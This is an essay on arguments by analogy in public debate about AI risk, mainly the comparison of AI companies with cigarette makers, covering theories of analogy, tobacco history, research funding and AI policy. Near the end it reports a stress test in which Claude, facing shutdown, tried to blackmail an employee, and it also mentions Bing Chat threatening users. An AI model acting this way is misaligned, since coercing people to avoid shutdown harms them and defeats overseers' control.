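# Analogies in the Public Debate about AI Risk: Smoking, Nuclear Power, Aviation and Sport

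## How an argument by analogy works and what makes one apt

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with something older. Critics liken the companies that build AI models to cigarette makers, who sold a deadly product and denied the danger. Other writers compare AI with nuclear reactors, with airliners and the agencies that certify them, or with sports in which every competitor accepts a danger that all of them would prefer to eliminate. Most of these comparisons are about conduct, including whether a company's assurances can be trusted, how much danger it may impose on people who never agreed to it, and whether rivals could slow down together. The comparisons usually take up a sentence or two, and the speaker rarely states exactly what conclusion they support.

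A typical argument by analogy is "AI companies are like cigarette companies, so their safety claims deserve no trust." The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out the standard form of such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something close to it.

In the example, S is the cigarette industry. It is the source case, the familiar case on which the argument draws. T is the target case, the one about which the speaker wants to establish something new: here the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Psychologists use slightly different words. For Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, the source is also the "base", and the new statement about the target is a "candidate inference", a useful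 name because a candidate may still lose. The mapping states which part of the source case corresponds to which part of the target case. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

| | Source case: cigarette industry | Target case: AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Cigarette company | AI company |
| | Cigarette | AI model |
| | Smokers and the people around them | Users and everyone else whom the model affects |
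| Shared features | The company earns more if the public thinks the product safe | The same |
| | The company knows more about the product than outsiders do | The same |
| Inferred feature | Its safety claims deserved no trust | Its safety claims deserve no trust |

Even if every row above the last is true, the last row could still be false. The speaker also never mentioned the shared features, so listeners have to supply them, and they supply different ones. One may think of the profit motive, another of the addictiveness of nicotine. The difference matters because a product can be addictive while its maker tells the truth about it.

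### What an analogy can be for

An analogy can illustrate a claim, give evidence for it, or suggest a policy. Each use has its own standard of success, and much confusion comes from judging an analogy by the standard for a use the speaker didn't intend.

A doctor who tells a patient that a cigarette is like a time bomb is illustrating the claim that smoking does its harm after a long delay, with little happening in the meantime. The evidence for that claim comes from studies of smokers, and the comparison adds none. For the illustration to succeed, the patient has to know how time bombs work and recognize that the doctor means the delay, rather than the fuse or the noise. The illustration can fail if the patient misunderstands it, but the fact that cigarettes contain no explosives is not an objection to it.

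Sometimes, though, a speaker offers the likeness as a reason for believing something. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, among them its colour, its crooked path, its crackling noise and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so Franklin concluded from the likeness that it would probably attract lightning too, and he proposed an experiment to find out. His analogy can be challenged in a way that the time bomb cannot, because if the shared features had no connection with the attraction to points, the likeness would have given him no reason to expect that result.

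Arguments by analogy vary greatly in strength, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In a strong case, engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. In a much weaker one, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Among later philosophers, Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument not implausible, given how little he concluded from it, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the properties of planets that might matter to life.

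Their disagreement is partly about what it means for an analogy to make a conclusion plausible. It may mean that the conclusion has become more probable, or only that it deserves investigation. The cigarette argument could likewise mean that AI companies' safety claims are probably false, which needs a lot of support, or only that somebody other than the company should check those claims, which needs much less. The original sentence, with its "no trust", sounds like the stronger claim, but a speaker under pressure can usually retreat to the weaker one.

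Someone who uses an analogy to argue for a policy, for example that governments should treat AI as they treated cigarettes, must also show that the policy worked in the source case, that the reason it worked holds in the target case, and that its drawbacks would be acceptable there. Courts face a similar problem when they extend a rule to a new kind of case. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair brought down a lift. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the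 defects.

The reason behind the rule was that the injured person could not have inspected the product, and that reason was missing in the case of the crane. It therefore did not matter that a lift and a crane, as machines, have more in common than either has with a bottle of ginger beer.

In ordinary debate, people mix up using an analogy to illustrate a point, to provide evidence and to justify a policy. Someone compares AI companies to cigarette makers to illustrate a conflict of interest, a listener takes the comparison as evidence that the AI companies are lying, and a third person proposes warning labels. The accusation and the proposal each need support that the previous step did not provide.

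### Accounts of aptness

Two things can have a real and precise similarity that gives no support to an argument by analogy, so counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge one. Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. In both cases, everything stands in the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but that gives no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

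An argument by analogy therefore has to depend on relevance in some way, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an influential account of how in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). In her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, somebody wonders whether there are humans on the Moon, as there are on the Earth. Known similarities, such as both bodies being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. Features whose presence in the target is still unknown, such as humans on the Moon, make up the neutral analogy. John Maynard Keynes had used the same vocabulary in 1921.

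The comparison has one similarity and one difference, but the difference is decisive because humans breathe air and do not depend in any comparable way on the roundness of the ground. To show why, Hesse set out analogies in two-column tables and distinguished two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations connect a feature of the source to the matching feature of the target. Vertical relations connect features within one case, typically as cause and effect. For Hesse, an acceptable argument requires observable similarities between source and target. Its vertical relations must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. The properties and causal relations that are essential to the source must not be among the known differences.

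In the cigarette argument, the positive analogy includes a financial interest in seeming safe. The negative analogy includes a difference in public statements: the heads of several AI companies warn about the dangers of their own products, which cigarette makers generally did not do. The neutral analogy includes whether the developers hold findings that contradict what they tell the public, which is what a suspicious critic would most like to know.

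Each of Hesse's requirements is somewhat too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy about things that can't be observed and have no causal relations. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve features and the attraction to points, only a strong correlation, but his argument was still good. The word "essential" is also a problem, because what is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Hesse's own example was the theory of heat, which physicists had modelled on the flow of a fluid. Once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, she thought the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was so central to the theory of fluids. But someone who only wants to explain why a warm house cools faster with a window open could reasonably keep using it.

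In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner tried to explain how people work out what an analogy means. When people hear that a battery is like a reservoir, they understand that both store energy and release it to drive something else. It doesn't matter that both tend to be cylindrical, or that they differ in size and substance. Gentner distinguished attributes, which belong to a single object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In her account, people carry relations over from the source of an analogy to its target and leave most attributes behind.

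People who draw an analogy do not carry over every relation. In the old comparison of the atom with the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only "more massive than" carries over to the atom. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a connected system. Gravity pulls sun and planet together with a force F = Gm₁m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, R is the distance and G is a constant. The acceleration of each body is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body does the revolving. In the atom, electrical charges replace the masses in the formula for the force, but the force still depends on 1/R², and the lighter body still revolves. Temperature plays no part in either system. Gentner's systematicity principle is that people are more likely to carry over a relation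 that belongs to a system of interlocking relations than one that stands alone. Relations between relations, such as "the attraction *causes* the revolving", hold such a system together.

Part of Gentner's evidence was a small study whose test sentences included "A cigarette is like a time bomb". Participants wrote down what such comparisons meant to them, and judges who did not know the theory classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes in these statements, but not in the same participants' descriptions of single objects. Participants also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written down the most relational information. The 1983 paper summarises these results without giving figures. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, still defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets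 of elements.

The study measured which analogies people find apt, not whether their conclusions are true. Gentner acknowledged this in a footnote, where she treated the plausibility of the inferences as a separate matter. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with using systematicity to test whether an argument is good. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that simple life might by analogy exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer about 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars therefore matches Antarctica more fully than ancient Mars does, so by the systematicity principle the argument for life on Mars today should be the stronger one. But cold makes it harder for life to exist, so the extra match makes the conclusion less likely.

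Bartha's own account, published in 2010, starts from the vertical relations instead of the overall likeness and sets two requirements. First, the source case must contain a clear connection, which Bartha calls the prior association, between the shared features and the feature that the argument projects onto the target. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means above all that no critical difference blocks it.

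His example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone guesses by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test the guess, one should look at a proof of the result about rectangles and ask which of its ingredients are available in three dimensions; counting the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes is no use. A simple proof relies on the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. The areas of three faces that meet at a corner of the box add up to half the surface area, and their product is the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The guess is correct because the proof still works in three dimensions, even though the extra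 dimension is a large difference between rectangles and boxes.

The same procedure applies to arguments about companies, though they are less certain than proofs. Suppose someone explains the cigarette companies' conduct by saying that a company will tend to mislead the public when it profits from a belief in its product's safety and outsiders cannot check its claims. The features that matter are then the profit and the lack of a check. It makes no difference that a cigarette is made of tobacco and an AI model is a computer program. But if outsiders could test an AI model as thoroughly as its maker can, that would be a critical difference, as it was for the workman who could inspect his crane.

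Bartha's account is the most useful of the three for arguments that offer an analogy as evidence, because a critic can use it to work out where to look. It also accepts a firm statistical association when nobody knows the cause, so it covers Franklin's case. Gentner's work, unlike Bartha's, explains why some comparisons seem compelling immediately. But her distinction between attributes and relations needs a small adjustment before it can be used to judge arguments. For evidence, similarity is structural if it lies in the causes and relations that produced the outcome in the source case, and superficial if it lies in features that played no part in producing it. The swan example shows that relations, as well as attributes such as colour, can be superficial in this sense.

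### Four questions

Put together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask of any comparison between AI developers and another industry:

1. What caused the outcome in the source case?
2. Is that cause present in the target case?
3. Which difference between the cases would remove it?
4. Does an equally good source case point the other way?

The question of what caused the outcome in the source case comes from Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's prior association. People skip this question most often, perhaps because the outcome is so well known that its explanation seems obvious. Asking whether the same cause is present in the target case replaces counting similarities, because a single similarity is enough if it is the cause of the outcome. Asking whether any difference would remove that cause identifies the relevant differences, and a defender of the analogy can ignore the rest.

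The question about rival source cases has a different origin. Hesse, Gentner and Bartha mostly examine one source case at a time. But Bartha lists a clearly superior rival analogy among the things that can defeat an argument, and anyone who has watched lawyers at work knows how easily rivals turn up. A rival does not refute the original comparison. It forces both sides to say what caused the outcome in their own case, and often that is enough to show which of them has the better one. (Where many past cases are available it is better still to count outcomes across all of them, a method with difficulties of its own.)

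No formula turns the answers to these questions into a verdict. Nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy, and the philosopher John Norton thinks nobody will, because each good analogy depends on a particular fact that is true of both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and inferred that the Moon has mountains. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth, not because of a general law that similar things are similar in further ways. The cigarette argument also needs such a fact, presumably about how companies behave under certain incentives.

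Applying the questions to a weak argument shows how they work. Suppose someone argues that AI developers are like piano tuners. Both make many small adjustments, check the result and adjust again, and developers even call one stage of their work "fine-tuning". No piano has ever caused a catastrophe, however badly tuned, so on this argument no AI model will cause one either.

The comparison between tuning a piano and training an AI model is more than a pun. Both involve a connected system of relations, "adjust, check, adjust again", and the comparison might work well for explaining training to a musician. It fails as evidence about danger because tuning has nothing to do with why pianos are harmless. A piano produces only sound, and only while somebody is striking the keys, and an untuned piano is just as harmless. The feature that pianos share with AI models therefore played no part in producing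 the outcome, which makes it a surface similarity.

The real cause of the piano's harmlessness is largely missing from the target case. A language model with access to software tools can send messages, run programs and continue for many steps after a single instruction, and this capacity is the relevant difference between it and a piano. Someone could try to save the argument by restricting it to a program that only sorts photographs of leaves. The conclusion is probably true of such a program, but it is no longer about the systems that worry people.

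A source case that points the other way is also easy to find. Dog breeders work in small steps too, checking the results and selecting again, and some of them have produced dogs that attack people. The repeated selection helped cause the dangerous trait, so on the question of cause, dog breeding is a better source case than piano tuning. To make it a good argument about AI, its defender would still have to show that training selects for something like aggression.

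### The range of analogies for AI

AI is so general a technology that there are always rival source cases to compare it to. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, gives a non-exhaustive list of 55 analogies and frames used in debates among experts, policymakers and the public. Maas sorts them into five themes: what AI is (for example, a brain, an alien or a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process or "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal or a slave), what it can do (a weapon, a judge or the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). For each entry, Maas notes what it brings to a policymaker's attention. Treating AI as a product suggests safety regulations and liability for defects, while treating it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons suggests arms races and proliferation.

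These metaphors for AI conflict with one another. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarizing Maas's work, points out that nobody can see into a black box, while scientists can study and explain how an organism develops and works. Each metaphor also leaves things out. Treating AI as a product draws attention to the finished system and away from dangers that arise during development, and it is poorly suited to damage to fundamental rights that does not look like consumer harm.

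Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology:

- **Invention and investment.** The image of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" arguably helped to keep engineers interested in the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its EV1.
- **Research on a technology's effects.** The likeness between software code and legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society.
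- **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by dwelling on the injuries; the same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
- **The making of policy.** Asbestos and genetically modified organisms coloured the early debate about nanotechnology.
- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of that description replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A collage suggests copyright infringement, an inspection does not.

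The analogy that judges accept for a chatbot can have large financial consequences for its maker. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users create. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if judges regard the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for whatever it produces if they regard it as a creator of content.

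The evidence that metaphors make this much difference comes mostly from case histories, in which it is hard to tell whether the metaphor drove the policy or merely accompanied it. Maas recounts how Soviet philosophers in the early 1950s rejected the analogy between man and machine, which turned Soviet research away from "thinking machines". But the same campaign attacked genetics and linguistics, so hostility to ideas that the authorities associated with America may explain most of the outcome. In the copyright cases, the parties had an incentive to choose the comparison that suited them. Experiments can separate these possibilities better, and the one that Maas cites, on describing crime as a beast or as a virus, found an effect too small to change which kind of policy the majority preferred.

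Perhaps the more serious worry is that a poor analogy can become entrenched. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that atoms give off light somewhat as tuning forks give off sound, so they spent years searching the spectra of the elements for the patterns of frequencies this would produce. The analogy was wrong, and the correct explanation came with quantum theory. The physicists could at least check their analogy against the spectra, but a statute that rests on a poor one can stay in force for decades.

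Maas asks policymakers to notice which analogies they are using, what each hides, and what others they could have chosen, but he does not recommend giving analogies up. He also says that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a purpose. That standard is reasonable for illustrations and for many of the 55 frames, which are ways of looking at AI more than definite claims about it. It is too lenient for the cigarette argument. Whether AI companies' safety claims deserve trust depends on what those companies know and say, and an analogy that leads people to the wrong answer has failed as evidence, even if it suited someone's purpose.

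The frames in Maas's collection describe the technology and include very little about the people who build it. Steroids, for instance, appear as an image of how AI boosts a worker's output, with the worry that some workers gain an unfair advantage. Comparing AI developers with athletes who dope because their rivals do also uses steroids, but that argument is about competition among developers, so whether it is sound depends on different facts.

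## Cigarettes, oil and manufactured doubt

The strength of the cigarette comparison as evidence about AI companies depends on what the cigarette companies knew, what they told the public, and when. Historians can answer these questions in unusual detail because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents.

### What the cigarette companies knew and said

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer, and in 1950 an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Most smokers heard about the link later. In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, where many Americans got their medical information, ran an article called "Cancer by the carton", and by 1954 demand for cigarettes had fallen for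 the first time since the Great Depression.

In December 1953 the executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide what to do. They chose to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch. John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

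The first result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which filled a page in more than 400 newspapers in January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million readers. In it, the companies called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million in support for research that produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

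*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies, notes that those figures were true. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the resulting science was good. The companies did not need fraudulent studies, because honest research on the basic biology of cancer also left out cigarettes. The grants were useful in court as well. In 1990, jurors in a Mississippi liability trial saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had accepted the companies' money.

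Inside the companies, people wrote more frankly. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The US Surgeon General published his report on the hazards of smoking in 1964. In a 1969 memo, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote the now famous sentence "Doubt is our product" and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

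The companies also liked voluntary agreements with governments, such as those on warning labels. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew such agreements did not work. They promoted them to avoid binding rules and to gain credibility with ministers.

In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the leading tobacco companies had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote to combat organised crime. She found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public on matters including the diseases that smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed advantages of "light" cigarettes.

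Historians call this conduct manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort by an industry to make established evidence of harm look unsettled. Asking for more research on smoking was sensible in 1939, but not in 1969 for someone with access to a tobacco company's files. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the same method through the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The oil company Exxon is a close parallel. Its scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science.

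### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla used this history to guide what they looked for in computer science. Their paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to find European scientists with no tobacco connections who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

The study searched the websites and CVs of the tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. "Direct funding" means that the professor at some point won a grant or award from one of these companies. "Any financial tie" also covers a company-funded doctorate or fellowship and any past job at one of the companies, including an internship. The percentages exclude professors who had published too little about their funding to be classified.

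| | Direct funding | Any financial tie | All professors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 267 |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 135 |
| At least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 49 |

The 97% figure is the one that gets repeated. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, gives it and the 88% as shares of "faculty members", without mentioning the professors whose funding is unknown, who make up about a third of each group. When they are included, the share with a documented tie is at least 56% for AI and at least 65% for AI ethics. The true shares are unknown and could still be close to the published ones.

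The figures for direct funding are a bigger problem for the comparison with tobacco. Of the professors who had written about ethics, 58% had received direct funding, the same share as among professors working on AI in general. The groups are small, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the companies' interest in AI as such may be a large confounding factor. Still, the counts look more like a whole discipline partly funded by industry than like Project Whitecoat, in which a company sought out particular scientists to say particular things.

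*The Grey Hoodie Project* does not measure how tech companies' funding affected research. Tobacco researchers did compare sponsored work with unsponsored work, and found that symposia paid for by the industry were more skewed and of poorer quality. The closest evidence in *The Grey Hoodie Project* is a set of leaked Google documents telling the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff about research on certain topics. These documents concern Google's own employees, so applying them to a professor in Toronto with a Google grant requires a further inference, which Abdalla and Abdalla make cautiously. They claim that funding biases research whatever the donor intends, since people who need grants tend to ask questions that donors like. They do not claim that the companies intend to influence academics, because in the tobacco case only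 litigation revealed the companies' intentions.

They also admit that the tobacco comparison is "both polarizing and imperfect", because technology companies are widely thought to have done more good than harm, and because a death from smoking is much easier to point to than damage to a democracy from a recommendation algorithm. They used the analogy partly to provoke a gut reaction. Academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research and thought that peer review was enough protection.

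Provoking a gut reaction is a poor use of an analogy, since the reaction would be just as strong if the likeness were false. But the comparison does answer the point about peer review. Medicine had peer review throughout the tobacco years, and peer review did not solve the problem. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and it works even if Google has nothing else in common with Philip Morris. (By his own criteria Mohamed Abdalla has a tie to the industry too. He discloses that he once interned at Google and that one of his funders gets about a third of its money from companies.)

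### Demands for more evidence

The Plaza Hotel strategy was to ask for more research, and some writers hear the same request in today's debates about AI regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) invite readers to guess who said what about tobacco, climate change and AI. A cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 insisted on "reasonably positive evidence" before anybody acted. Members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024 complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the scientific base too uncertain for drastic action on climate change.

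The quiz is effective, but it shows only that the statements are worded alike. "There is not enough evidence" was false about cigarettes in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report. When the members of Congress said in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, that was a fair description, because nobody could then point to any such casualties. Showing that a demand for evidence is manufactured doubt requires showing that the evidence already exists.

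Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on anybody's motives. Evidence about AI comes largely from the companies that build it, and they release what suits them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat took on aggressive personas and threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Hiscott adds a report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a benchmark, not the version it released. Companies also have a reason not to write things down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a danger may end up in front of a jury. Governments that wait for evidence under these conditions may therefore wait a long time.

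Casper and colleagues propose distinguishing rules about what developers may do (substantive regulation) from rules about how they go about it (process regulation). A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most powerful models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part in February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for studying AI.

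Critics may object that reporting requirements are a burden and will later turn into prohibitions. Casper and colleagues reply that several large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because legislators found the contents persuasive. The second reply is somewhat too simple, because officials can misread information and a company has some reason to fear a regulator who must justify a budget. But these are weak reasons for keeping the public uninformed.

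One article that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. They point out that five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had undisclosed positions in industry. The history of tobacco explains why this failure to disclose matters, but the failure does not show that the article is wrong. The article demands a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", but it also asks for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring.

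Bommasani and a larger group restated the position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argue that policy should draw on evidence and help generate it, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which treats predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harms. Newsom had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that rules must rest on empirical evidence. In September 2025 he signed another, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

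People still disagree about whether a government should restrict AI development itself because of a danger that nobody has yet observed. The venture capitalist Martin Casado first wants to know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them against. On the other side, Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

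The history of smoking is a limited guide to AI because epidemiologists could establish the harm of cigarettes without the companies' permission, by comparing deaths among smokers and non-smokers. Outsiders who want to study an AI model usually need access that only its developer can grant. Both sides tend to overlook this difference. On this point, it makes the case for compulsory disclosure stronger for AI than it was for tobacco, but it also means that nobody can yet say that AI companies are denying a catastrophe that independent science has established. Casper and colleagues and Hiscott both quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green had helped to run this tactic himself, but his "always" is too strong, because demanding proof is also how people find out that an alarm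 is false.

### Amodei's warning about silence

In a November 2025 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies if they didn't talk about the dangers of AI. Those companies, he said, knew about dangers but did not talk about them, let alone prevent them.

Amodei said that Anthropic talks so much about risks because companies will repeat what the cigarette makers did if they stay silent. Some of what Anthropic publishes is unflattering. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a stress test in which Claude ran the email account of a fictional company. Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. A cigarette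 company of the 1950s would probably not have invited a television crew to discuss a result like that. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, raised the criticism that this was "safety theater", Amodei answered that people can already verify some of the company's claims and that others will depend on the future.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei was no longer speaking conditionally. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. If he is right, the contrast between secretive cigarette makers and candid AI companies holds for at most some of the AI companies.

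For the largest risks, though, Amodei's comparison breaks down because it depends on companies concealing a known harm. Tobacco executives denied a harm that epidemiologists had established and the companies' own files confirmed. Several AI companies, by contrast, publicise harms that are still uncertain, up to and including human extinction. Nobody has evidence that settles whether AI will escape human control, so companies have no such fact to conceal. A developer can still conceal a test result, a security breach or an internal forecast, and Amodei's warning makes good sense if it is about those things.

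The comparison also exaggerates how much candour would help. If the cigarette companies had admitted everything in 1954 but kept selling, fewer people would have smoked, and those who did would have known what they were choosing. When an AI company warns of a catastrophe but keeps building, most people have no such choice, because the catastrophe would also harm people who aren't its customers.

### Whether the warnings are themselves a strategy

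Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have found a more effective tactic than denial, which is to have their executives talk about future harm so large that present harm looks trivial. Tobacco companies instead called the evidence of present harm too weak. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes.

Kayser-Bril bases his case on events in 2023. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, all documented problems that rules could address at the companies' expense. In March, Elon Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril, none of the executives who signed observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European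 Commission, repeated its words in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules the companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the extinction story worked than that they planned it together in a hotel.

The timing fits a diversion, but it would also fit if the executives were sincere, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had alarmed many people at once. If the campaign was meant as a diversion, it had mixed results. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on present-day uses and also imposed special duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The comparison with the voluntary agreements on cigarettes is the strongest part of the argument, and it would apply even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

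Other critics suspect other motives. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) observes that Amodei wants the kind of regulation that Anthropic can afford. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve their own interests. Philip Morris faced the same charge when it supported regulating cigarettes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, accused Anthropic of using a warning about cyberattacks to manipulate legislators, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*. In September 2026, the British politician Darren Jones mentioned claims that the warnings are "marketing hype" before the companies sell shares to the public, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Jones did not take a side on whether the warnings were hype or humanity could end, and wanted governments to step in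 either way.

The blogger Alexander (2026) rejects all these stories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He first points to people with nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both now campaign about the danger, and Hinton left Google to do so. LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company and is not worried.

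Alexander also argues that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate on the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race in which safety would suffer, and he wanted the competitors to cooperate.

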